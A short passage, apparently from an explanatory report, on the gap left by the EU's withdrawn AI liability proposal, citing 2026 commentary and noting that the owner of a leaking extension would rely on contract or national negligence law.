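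The EU had planned a separate AI liability law but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. That October, lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, the owner of the leaking extension would have to rely mainly on the contract with the tool's provider or on national negligence law, which usually requires proof that the provider was at fault.
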